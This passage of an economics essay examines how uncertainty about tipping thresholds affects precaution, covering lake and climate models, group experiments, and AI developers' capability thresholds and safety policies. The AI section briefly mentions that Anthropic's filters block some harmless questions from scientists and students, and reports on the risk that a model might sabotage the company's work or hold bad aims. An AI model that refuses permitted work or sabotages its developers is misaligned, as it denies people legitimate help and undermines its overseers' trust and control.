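Learning by surviving removes the sudden jump to the cap, but greater uncertainty can still reduce precaution. Under "40 to 160", a manager who can see whether tipping has occurred stops at 95 and accepts a 46% chance of tipping, instead of 75%. Under "60 to 140", the same ability makes the manager less careful, because tipping early does less harm to someone who can then collect the remaining units. The best stock is lowest, at about 77, when the range extends 23 units either side of the average, and it rises again as the range widens further.

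Survival never changes the manager's plan. Under "40 to 160", a manager who reaches 90 safely now expects the threshold to be at 125 instead of 100, but still stops at 95. The plan to stop there already assumed that the lake would still be clear, because the manager would have done something else if it had tipped. In the total-loss model, no decision is left after tipping, so the stopping point is the same for a single choice and for a series of steps. A single step is therefore enough, which fits Diekert's finding that it is best to test for a disastrous threshold at most once.

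### What climate models find

Climate economists have used this learning rule to calculate carbon prices. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2011) adds a temperature threshold to DICE, a standard model of the world economy and the climate. In the main runs, the threshold is assumed to be equally likely to lie anywhere from the 2005 temperature to 4.33°C above the pre-industrial level, with an average of 2.5°C. Crossing it permanently changes one part of the climate or economy. The table shows the results for four such changes. The peak temperatures in the last column follow from the chances of tipping, because all thresholds in the range are equally likely.

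| What tipping changes | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ | Chance of ever tipping | Peak warming if it never tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner ignores tipping | $12 | 68% | 3.2°C |
| Warming from doubled CO₂ rises from 3 to 6°C | $18 | 46% | 2.4°C |
| Damage grows with the cube of warming, not the square | $16 | 48% | 2.4°C |
| Lasting release of methane | $16 | 51% | 2.5°C |
| CO₂ leaves the air 75% more slowly | $13 | 61% | 2.9°C |

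In provisional runs with a known threshold at 2.5°C, the planner never crossed it. Compared with those runs, uncertainty around the same average makes the planner slightly more careful about the two most damaging changes and less careful about the weakening of the processes that remove CO₂. This matches the one-shot model, in which less uncertainty is needed to reduce caution when the loss from tipping is smaller.

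Lemoine and Traeger also varied the upper limit of the planner's belief about the threshold from 3 to 5°C. A higher limit slightly lowered the 2015 carbon price and slightly raised the peak concentration of CO₂. Lowering the limit to 3°C affected the price slightly more than making the planner strongly averse to ambiguity (having little confidence in the probabilities themselves), which added a dollar at most. These runs don't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because raising the limit from 4.33 to 5°C also raises the average threshold from 2.5 to about 2.8°C.

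*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) reports in its published version that possible tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, with the effect growing over time, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The draft explains that the effect grows because each further bit of warming covers a larger share of the remaining range of possible thresholds. Each tonne of CO₂ causes less warming when the concentration is already high, but this usually only partly offsets the increase. Eventually cutting emissions becomes cheap enough that the planner holds the temperature steady, which removes the risk of tipping.

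*Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) confirms that ambiguity aversion raises the optimal carbon tax. Here knowing less calls for more caution, but the effect depends on the planner's attitude to poorly known probabilities. In the 2011 runs, ambiguity aversion reduced the chance of tipping by less than six percentage points.

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) notes that Cai and Lontzek (2019), like Lemoine and Traeger, found that the risk of tipping substantially raises the best carbon tax. That finding comes from adding a possible threshold to a model that had none, so it leaves open whether greater uncertainty about the threshold should raise the tax further.

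### When bad weather does the testing

In these models the manager learns about the threshold only by choosing to go further. In the reserve model by Décamps and colleagues, random shocks can also push the reserve to a new low and tip it. A tipped reserve grows more slowly but still has some value.

To choose well, the manager then has to keep track of the reserve's lowest level so far as well as its current level. A reserve of 60 that has never been below 55 is in more danger than one that once fell to 30 and recovered to 60, because its threshold could be just below 55.

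The best rule is usually to let the reserve grow to a certain limit and take out anything above it. The lower the reserve has fallen without tipping, the lower this limit is. If a drought takes the reserve to a new low without tipping it, the manager learns that those levels are safe and is willing to keep a smaller reserve afterwards.

Décamps and colleagues also compare this manager with one who knows that the reserve will tip if it returns to its lowest level so far. The manager who doesn't know the threshold keeps a smaller reserve. But the threshold can't be above the lowest level so far, and this manager believes it is probably below it, which makes this manager more optimistic as well as more uncertain.

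If the reserve is at a new low but still large, the manager may want to take out a lot at once. Sometimes that is the best policy, but in other cases no best policy exists. A sudden drop to the target level could overshoot the threshold, and after tipping, a unit left in the reserve can be worth more than a unit taken out. Drawing the reserve down gradually avoids overshooting but wastes time, so a faster drawdown is always slightly better. The manager can only approach the ideal by finding the tipping point "as fast as possible" and stopping there.

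### When nobody notices the crossing

All of this assumes that the manager knows immediately when the system has tipped. An ice sheet could pass its threshold decades before anyone could tell. Liski and Salanié's model includes a random delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe, so a catastrophe may already be on its way. They call the probability of this, given that nothing has happened yet, the legacy of the past.

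Suppose a manager believes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the stock has just jumped from 0 to 50, and a triggered catastrophe takes ten years on average to strike. The legacy, which is the probability that a catastrophe has already been triggered, starts at 50%. If no catastrophe strikes, it falls to 27% after ten years and 5% after thirty. A manager whose stock rose to 50 long ago can therefore feel much safer than one whose stock rose there last year.

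A delay lowers the present value of the damage from crossing the threshold. Suppose each unit of stock is worth 1, the catastrophe does a fixed 30 of damage whenever it strikes, and the discount rate is 5% a year. Without a delay, the manager stops at 70, where the hazard is 1 in 30. With the ten-year delay, the damage has a present value of only 20 at the time of crossing, so a manager who was sure that nothing had been triggered would stop at 80.

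The legacy raises the stopping point further. If it is 25% when the manager stops, there is a 25% chance that the catastrophe is already coming and the next unit can do no harm. The expected cost of crossing falls from 20 to 15, so the manager stops at 85. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their carbon-budget version, if the legacy is above a critical level, the best plan is never to stop, which makes the catastrophe certain.

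The opposite happens if the damage depends strongly on the stock when the catastrophe strikes. Reducing the stock then limits the damage, so a larger legacy calls for a larger cut. Liski and Salanié illustrate this with a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. If the planner cares mainly about preventing deaths, the best policy is a strict lockdown at first. As time passes without a collapse, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and lets infections return to their starting level. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level. A planner who cares mainly about production lets infections grow and then holds them steady, at a higher level if the legacy is larger.

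When tipping isn't visible, uncertainty about the threshold therefore has an additional effect. If the stock has just reached 50, a manager who believes the threshold is between 60 and 140 knows that tipping hasn't been triggered, while one who believes it is between 0 and 200 sees a 25% chance that it has. That chance is a reason for restraint only if a lower stock would reduce the damage.

In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the stock only grows, so restraint can't reduce existing damage. Crossing the threshold raises the chance of a catastrophe that ends all benefits, but the manager never sees the crossing. Two effects encourage caution. The irreversibility effect is that every action brings the stock permanently closer to the threshold. The pseudo-learning effect is that surviving makes it more likely that the threshold is still ahead, so there is more left to protect. They call it "pseudo"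 because the manager gets no direct evidence about the threshold.

In their main example, the manager would choose an action of 2 each year if the future didn't matter. There is a 90% chance that the threshold was crossed at the start and a 10% chance that it lies 10 units ahead. Once it is crossed, a catastrophe strikes after one year on average. The manager starts with an action of 1.85, whereas one who knew that the threshold was 10 units ahead would start with 0.59. After about five years without a catastrophe, the chance that the threshold was crossed at the start has fallen to 6%. From then until the stock reaches 10, after about 18 years, the uncertain manager is more careful than the informed one, partly because the fast start used up more than half the distance.

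In this example, survival restores caution only after a period of recklessness. The uncertain manager is also more pessimistic, expecting a threshold of 1 on average instead of 10, so the example doesn't show the effect of a wider spread alone.

Whether the manager can see the crossing matters most near the top of the range of possible thresholds. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere in that range, and the other numbers are as before. Near the top, a manager who would have noticed a crossing but has seen none knows that the threshold is just ahead, so the best action is about 0.2. If the manager wouldn't notice, the threshold has almost certainly been crossed already, and the best action is close to 2.

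Being too pessimistic can make people too reckless. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, consider a series of office-holders who each start with the same belief and ignore what survival has shown since. If that belief exaggerates the chance that the threshold has already been crossed, they take too many risky actions because they think there is little left to save. A temporary cap on early actions then makes society better off. Guillouet and Martimort prove this only when the possible threshold ahead is very close or very far away.

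They present the cap as a justification for the precautionary principle, but it corrects for a mistaken belief. Their formula gives no reason for a cap if the office-holders start with the right probability. If the office-holders underestimate the chance that the threshold has been crossed, a minimum level of activity may be better than a cap.

### Expecting to know more later

How much a manager expects to learn is separate from how uncertain they are now. Two managers can be equally uncertain today even if only one expects a survey to settle the question next year. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) puts this kind of expected progress at the centre of its economic interpretation of the precautionary principle.

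The manager who believes the threshold lies between 40 and 160 can look at the lake between steps. Without a survey, the best stock is 95. If a survey will locate the threshold exactly in one year and the discount rate is 4%, raising the stock from 40 to 41 today instead of waiting gains one year's use of that unit, worth about 0.04. But it has a 1 in 120 chance of tipping the lake and reducing the manager's payoff from 40 to 30, an expected loss of about 0.08. The manager should therefore wait at 40. If the survey is ten years away, the best stock in the meantime is about 62.

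The coming survey also changes how the manager should respond to a wider range of possible thresholds. Without it, caution peaks when the range extends 23 units either side of the average. With a survey due in a year, caution keeps rising until the range extends about 65 units either side, and barely falls after that. This is because the survey provides information without any risk of tipping, whereas a manager who learns by surviving must take that risk first.

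This agrees with a long line of research, which Guillouet and Martimort trace to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974). Keeping options open has value when an action can't be undone and its consequences are uncertain. Guillouet and Martimort cite later work on climate, including Kolstad (1996), that concludes that expecting better information justifies stronger cuts in emissions now. But they also cite Karp and Zhang (2006), who found that expecting more precise information raises current emissions in some settings.

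Expecting news is a weaker reason for restraint if the manager can undo the harm. In Brozović and Schlenker's lake model, a manager who learns next year that the loading was too high can lower it and end the damage, so there is less reason to keep the loading low until the survey. Expecting news can even be a reason for less restraint if restraint is the choice that can't be undone. For example, if the only way to cut the loading is to build a treatment plant that can't be resold, the manager may do better to wait a year and find out whether the lake needs it.

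In Keller and colleagues' climate model, uncertainty about the threshold could reduce the best near-term cuts in emissions, and the planner may also learn more later. They found that significant cuts can still be justified.

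## Does threshold uncertainty also weaken restraint among several parties?

So far, we have assumed that one manager chooses the stock and bears the whole loss from tipping. Most real stocks have several users, such as the farms around a lake or the countries that share the atmosphere. When the threshold is less certain, it is easy to confuse the claim that a single well-informed planner should sometimes be less careful with the claim that several self-interested parties will be less careful, whether or not they should be.

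### Ten farms on one lake

In the one-shot lake model, each unit of stock is worth 1, tipping causes a loss of 100, and the average threshold is 100. Suppose ten farms share the lake. Each can add up to 13 units, so the total cap is still 130, and each bears a tenth of the loss, or 10.

If everyone knows the threshold is 100 and nine farms stop just short of 10 units each, the tenth should stop there too. It would gain 3 units and lose 10 by going up to 13. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. There is also a bad equilibrium in which every farm adds 13 units, because one farm cannot save the lake by holding back when the other nine add 117. The farms therefore only have to agree on the good equilibrium, since no farm then has a reason to break the agreement.

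If the threshold is uncertain, a farm's last unit of restraint no longer determines whether the lake tips but only slightly changes the probability, and the farm counts only its own tenth of the loss. The farms therefore relax their restraint until giving up one more unit would add ten percentage points to the chance of tipping, while a planner would stop when it adds one. The table assumes that beliefs about the threshold follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

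| σ | Planner's best stock | Lowest stock the farms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | just under 100 | just under 100 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| 2.4 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 130 |
| 24.2 | 75.8 | 130 |

The farms' caution also rises and then falls as uncertainty grows, but it peaks at σ = 2.4 instead of the planner's 24.2, because each farm bears only a tenth of the loss. Between those two spreads, the farms become less careful as uncertainty grows, although as a group they have reason to become more careful. At σ = 5 their combined value is 30 units, compared with 87.7 under a planner.

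### Countries and treaties

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) applies this reasoning to countries cutting emissions. Each unit cut is worth b to every country. Cutting q units costs a country cq²/2, and every country loses X if the total cut falls short of a threshold. In Barrett's example there are 20 countries, b and c are both 1, and the threshold is 600. Without a threshold, countries acting alone would cut 1 unit each, or 20 in total, while a planner acting for all of them would cut 400 in total.

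Reaching 600 takes 30 units from each country, which is worthwhile for the group if X is at least 50. A country that expects the others to contribute their 30 units will contribute its own if X is at least 420.5.

A treaty can then hold all 20 countries together. Suppose X is 500 and one country leaves. The other 19 do best by cutting so much less that the leaver has to cut 32.6 units instead of 30 to avoid the catastrophe, so it is better off staying. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." If climate damage is only gradual, a treaty in the same model can hold together no more than three countries.

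Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 590 to 610, and X is still 500. A planner would cut 610 to remove all risk. But a country's last unit now lowers the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points, which is worth 25 to that country, plus 1 for the reduction in gradual damage. The unit costs about 30, so the country cuts less. The same holds for every country, and the only equilibrium is a total cut of 20. The uncertainty therefore raises the planner's best cut by 10 units but lowers the countries' actual cut by 580.

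The next table shows how large X must be to justify removing all risk, first for a planner and then for countries that would each cut less if they gained by doing so alone.

| Possible thresholds | Planner | Countries acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 600 exactly | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 263 | 10,950 |

Barrett's own figures for countries acting alone are higher, such as 8,703 for the range from 590 to 610, because he compares the costs of all 20 countries with the damage to one. The corrected figures weaken his claim that even slight uncertainty is ruinous, but the required damage still rises much faster for the countries than for the planner.

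In this model too, the planner's best cut rises with uncertainty and then falls. If X is 80, it is 600 when the threshold is known, 610 and 650 for the next two ranges, and only 400 for "500 to 700", where the planner ignores the threshold. The countries acting alone never cut more than 20.

Uncertainty about the damage from crossing the threshold does not weaken restraint in this way if the countries are risk-neutral, because they act on the average damage. As long as the threshold is known, each country still has a strong reason not to fall short.

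### Poker chips in Magdeburg

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 for buying poker chips to contribute to the group, and another €20 they could not spend on chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

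With a known threshold of 150 chips, the group does best if everyone contributes 15. Each player then ends up with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody contributes. A player who expects the others to contribute 15 each should do the same, since giving nothing saves €6 but costs more than €15.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, an expensive chip was worth €0.20 to the player who bought it and €2 to the whole group. The group should therefore contribute 200 chips, but a selfish player should contribute none.

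With the known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. With the uncertain threshold, all ten groups failed, and only one had contributed enough to have any chance of success, at 7%. Average contributions were 151 chips with the known threshold and 77 with the uncertain one.

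The players with the uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others, averaging 166 chips, and pledged slightly more. But 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known. They still gave more than selfish players would, and about a third bought exactly the ten cheap chips.

### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range of possible thresholds around the same average of 150 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after its €0.05 return. If the range is W chips wide, buying the chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15/W. If the others do their part, the purchase is therefore worthwhile only when W is below 15.8.

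| Possible thresholds | Groups that removed all risk | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

The six other groups in the "145 to 155" condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed as the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicts. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a separate confirmation.

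In these games uncertainty was fixed from the start, whereas scientists usually learn more as a threshold gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore gave some groups better information partway through the game. Forty groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others started out knowing only that it was between $0 and $240, and in round 6 some of these groups were given a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

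The narrowest range increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, though not reliably, and the middle range did not help. Groups that start badly may therefore recover if they receive precise enough information about the threshold.

Unlike in the chip game, players in this game lose a share of what they have left, so a group that has already contributed a lot has less to protect. A planner for the six players would contribute $120 if the threshold was known, $132 if it was between $108 and $132, $156 if it was between $84 and $156, and only about $107 if it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. The best contribution rises and then falls as uncertainty grows, even without any conflict between the players, so a low contribution under the widest range is not in itself evidence of free-riding.

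The Magdeburg experiment that supplied this game had 180 players and 13 possible thresholds from €0 to €240. When groups knew the threshold, they contributed €121 on average, close to the €120 a planner would have contributed. When all 13 values were equally likely, they contributed €101 on average, close to the planner's €100, though individual groups varied widely. Selfish players would have contributed €40 at most in that case.

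In a third condition, another student secretly decided how likely each threshold would be, so the players did not know the probabilities either. Average group contributions fell to €83, with a range of €26 to €118. Groups that gave more in the first round usually gave more later. Afterwards, 40% of these players said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% of those who knew the odds and 3% of those who knew the threshold. Not knowing the probabilities seems to have made the players depend more on early signs of one another's intentions.

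### When an unknown threshold helps

In the laboratory games, players start on the wrong side of the threshold and have to pay to reach safety. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, studies users who start on the safe side and share a resource that refills every year, such as a freshwater reservoir that salt water will spoil forever if they take too much in any year. They know that their current total use is safe, but not how much more they could safely take.

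If users take more and survive, they learn only that the new level is safe, not how close the threshold is. The working-paper version, Diekert (2015), compares this to walking towards a cliff in the dark. Two small steps carry the same total risk as one large step but delay the benefit, so users do any experimenting in the first period. If they survive, they stay at the new level.

In Diekert's main example, each user's yearly benefit is the square root of the amount taken, and every threshold from 0 to 100 is equally likely at the outset. If next year's benefits count 80% as much as this year's, his formulas give these results for a group whose present use of 50 is safe:

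| Number of users | Total use after the first year's experiment | Chance of destroying the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0% |
| 5 | 54 | 8% |
| 10 | 75 | 50% |

Ten users take far too much risk, because each keeps the whole gain from taking more while all of them share the danger. But if their present use is 64 or more, they can all agree to stay at that level, as a single owner would. They can do this without knowing the threshold, because their present use is an obvious place to stop. Each also has a valuable yearly share to lose, and the next unit is dangerous because few possible thresholds remain above that level.

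Diekert concludes that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears once users can learn over time. However, there is always a second equilibrium in which everyone drains the resource at once because they expect the others to. In his example with ten users, holding back is still the better choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will drain it. If users learn of a crossing only after a delay, experimenting is less damaging, but any experiment still takes place in the first period. Diekert still finds that more uncertainty leads to higher use, partly because users have more to gain from an experiment.

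### When wider uncertainty raises contributions

Uncertainty can also make selfish parties contribute more. In McBride's (2004) *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, each person decides whether to make a fixed contribution to a project that succeeds only if enough people contribute. A person who values the project at v and pays c to contribute will do so if the chance of deciding the outcome is at least c/v. In equilibrium, people contribute until one more contribution would be too unlikely to decide the outcome.

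Suppose ten people can each contribute at a cost of 1. Under a narrow belief, the number of contributors needed is 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Under a wider belief with the same average, it is 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%.

| Value of success to each person | Contributors, narrow belief | Contributors, wide belief |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 7 |
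| 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 0 |

If the project is very valuable, even a 10% chance of being the decisive seventh contributor is worth the cost, and people have that chance only under the wide belief. If the project is worth less, people contribute only when they are quite likely to be decisive, which happens less often under the wide belief. In the 2006 published version, McBride describes the relation between uncertainty and contributions as not monotonic.

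This mirrors the planner's result, in which caution keeps rising over a wider range of uncertainty when the loss from tipping is larger. For a group, however, restraint depends on the value to each person compared with that person's own cost, not on the total value to everyone. In the chip game, the value to each person is €15, which is too little to justify buying expensive chips when the range is wide.

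McBride's own laboratory test supported these predictions only moderately. People contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be decisive, but less consistently than the theory predicts. The outlook is worse when people can choose how much to give. Nitzan and Romano found in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990) that selfish contributors then always provide too little once the cost is uncertain enough.

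### What the group results add

The group results show that uncertainty can weaken a group's restraint even when it is far too small to justify a planner in taking less precaution. In the chip game with thresholds from 100 to 200, each player could have had €30 if the group had contributed 200 chips. Players ended up with less than €20 on average, so contributing less was a mistake for the group, although it was reasonable for each selfish member.

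Parties who relax because others bear most of the loss therefore need an agreement that holds without a known threshold, whereas a planner who relaxes for good reasons needs no correction. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Narrowing the uncertainty would also help, but in their experiment it had to shrink to about 3% either side of the average threshold, and even then most groups did not eliminate the risk.

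None of these experiments tests whether a single planner should become less careful, because none had one person choose for the whole group and bear the whole loss. Most also used equal players and small sums of money, whereas governments and rival AI developers differ in size and can watch and punish one another for years. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how far restraint would fall among such parties.

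## How do AI developers act when they cannot tell whether a danger level has been reached?

AI developers face a problem similar to the lake manager's. Their models grow more capable with each release, and at some unknown point a model may be able to cause serious harm. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each published a safety framework describing dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards. One such ability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards for it include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

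Developers usually call these descriptions capability thresholds. The company decides where to set them, unlike a lake's threshold, which is a physical fact.

### Doubt about the model and doubt about the line

A developer may not know whether its model has reached a stated level, because tests measure a model's abilities imperfectly, as surveys do a fish stock. It may also not know whether serious harm begins at that level. Better tests would reduce the doubt about the model's abilities but would not show how much damage real attackers could do with those abilities.

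In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out that companies were defining their limits by model abilities without showing that those limits kept risk acceptable. A more principled limit would state how much risk is too much. For example, it might cap how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. US aviation has such a limit, under which failures that would prevent safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

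Estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended using risk limits to help set the capability levels, and then basing decisions mainly on those levels.

Anthropic has revised its danger levels several times. Its 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In 2024 the company decided that these abilities, as first defined, did not need stricter safeguards, and made them a checkpoint that prompts more testing. In April 2026, in the system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that its level for novel chemical and biological weapons, read literally, already covered many models, because they made weapons experts more productive in general. In May it rewrote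 the level, so that a model now reaches it only if it could replace the rare specialists a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit.

### Treating "not ruled out" as "reached"

Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability levels that required stricter safeguards, or already had those safeguards. A model that Anthropic could not show to be far enough away therefore needed the same protection as one that had definitely reached a level.

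Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 that month. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It applied them to Opus 4 without having determined whether that model needed them. It reasoned that acting early gave it time to test and improve the safeguards before they were essential, and that it could remove them if Opus 4 later proved to be below the level. The company had started work on them before Opus 4 was ready because it expected upcoming models to be more likely to reach the level, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

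OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that capability level as a precaution.

Google DeepMind instead builds a margin into its early-warning tests by setting an alert point that a model should pass before it reaches the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert point for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level but that a successor might reach it within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Passing an alert point therefore leads Google DeepMind to prepare safeguards, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI applied theirs.

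### How the rule responds to wider uncertainty

Suppose a capability level corresponds to a test score of 100, and the developer applies stricter safeguards unless it is 95% sure that the model's true score is below 100. The table shows how measurement error affects this rule. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true score of 80, safely below the level, gets the stricter safeguards anyway.

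| Standard deviation of the error | Highest measured score that avoids the safeguards | Chance that a model at 80 gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 83.6 | 36% |
| 20 | 67.1 | 74% |

A developer who follows the cannot-rule-out rule fixes the chance of a mistake in advance, without considering the benefit. The safety margin is therefore always 1.645 standard deviations, and it keeps growing as uncertainty grows. In the one-shot model, the lake manager's margin eventually shrank as uncertainty grew, because the manager weighed the added risk of each unit against its benefit.

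Real frameworks are less exact than this example. Anthropic's first policy required a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up between a tested model and the next level. In 2024 the company dropped the number because the science of testing was not mature enough to support it, and asked instead for an argument that a model was far enough from the level. The new policy did not define "far enough", so the size of the margin became a matter of judgement.

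Judging whether a model has reached a danger level has become harder as models have improved. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, which left the company relying on noisy trends and its own staff's opinions. A paper for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

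Anthropic has mostly responded to this uncertainty by adding precautions. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). It did not want to rely only on that judgement, so it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required this kind of analysis only for models that had reached the level.

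In April 2026, Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had reached the danger level for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the filters and access controls anyway. By July, it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having reached that level and giving it the same protections as an earlier model. Later that year, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model with bad aims to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

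### What the rule costs

The filters use what Anthropic described in 2025 as a moderate amount of extra computing power, and they sometimes block harmless questions from scientists and students. ASL-3 security involves more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. If the model was below the danger level, these measures bring little benefit beyond practice in using them.

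The rule also weakens the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed the level. Anthropic notes that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may analyse this question in less detail, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. That is sensible for one release, but the company may learn less about where its models stand relative to the level.

A developer can decide to apply safeguards and still fail to apply them everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), citing the company's August 2026 risk report, reported that the filters had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors. The cannot-rule-out rule had triggered the right protection, but Anthropic did not apply it to these conversations.

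The burden is greatest when the required safeguards do not exist yet, because a strict reading of the rule then requires the developer to stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

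### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The farms around the lake had the same problem. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, or when every rival with such models can show that they are safe. In other cases it says it would strongly consider a pause.

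The burden of proof has also shifted for some levels. In 2025, stricter safeguards applied unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below a level. Under the July 2026 version, the level for automated AI research counts as met only "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. Either Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or AI is advancing as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier pace, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research.

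Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the level. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the level had not been crossed. A plausible crossing would have required the stricter safeguards under the 2025 rule, but it did not under the new wording.

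On November 10, Anthropic told investors that the level had been met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner explains that the company would act on a forecast because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has been done, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Anthropic had already admitted that it had recognised one significant acceleration only afterwards. The day before the filing, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself reached the level.

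Outsiders cannot check this forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the public part of that assessment as showing that the level had already been crossed. Google DeepMind lists both of its levels for automating AI research as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting group FutureSearch.

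Reaching the level now leads to steps Anthropic has planned for itself, such as logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and reporting its findings to an outside reviewer. The company therefore still acts when it is unsure, in this case on a forecast, but it is no longer committed to stopping.

Doubt also carries less weight at the level for novel weapons than at the one for known weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the level for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, found that the same conclusion about the later Claude Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on the model's failures in tests run by people, such as its weak strategic judgement. Such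 tests are slow and their results depend on who runs them, so they are a weak basis for concluding that a model has not crossed a level.

### Could companies share the same levels?

Each developer currently sets its own danger thresholds and interprets its own tests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that this invites a race to the bottom, because a company can claim to meet commitments similar to its rivals' while using a weaker threshold. They propose a shared minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving companies free to be stricter.

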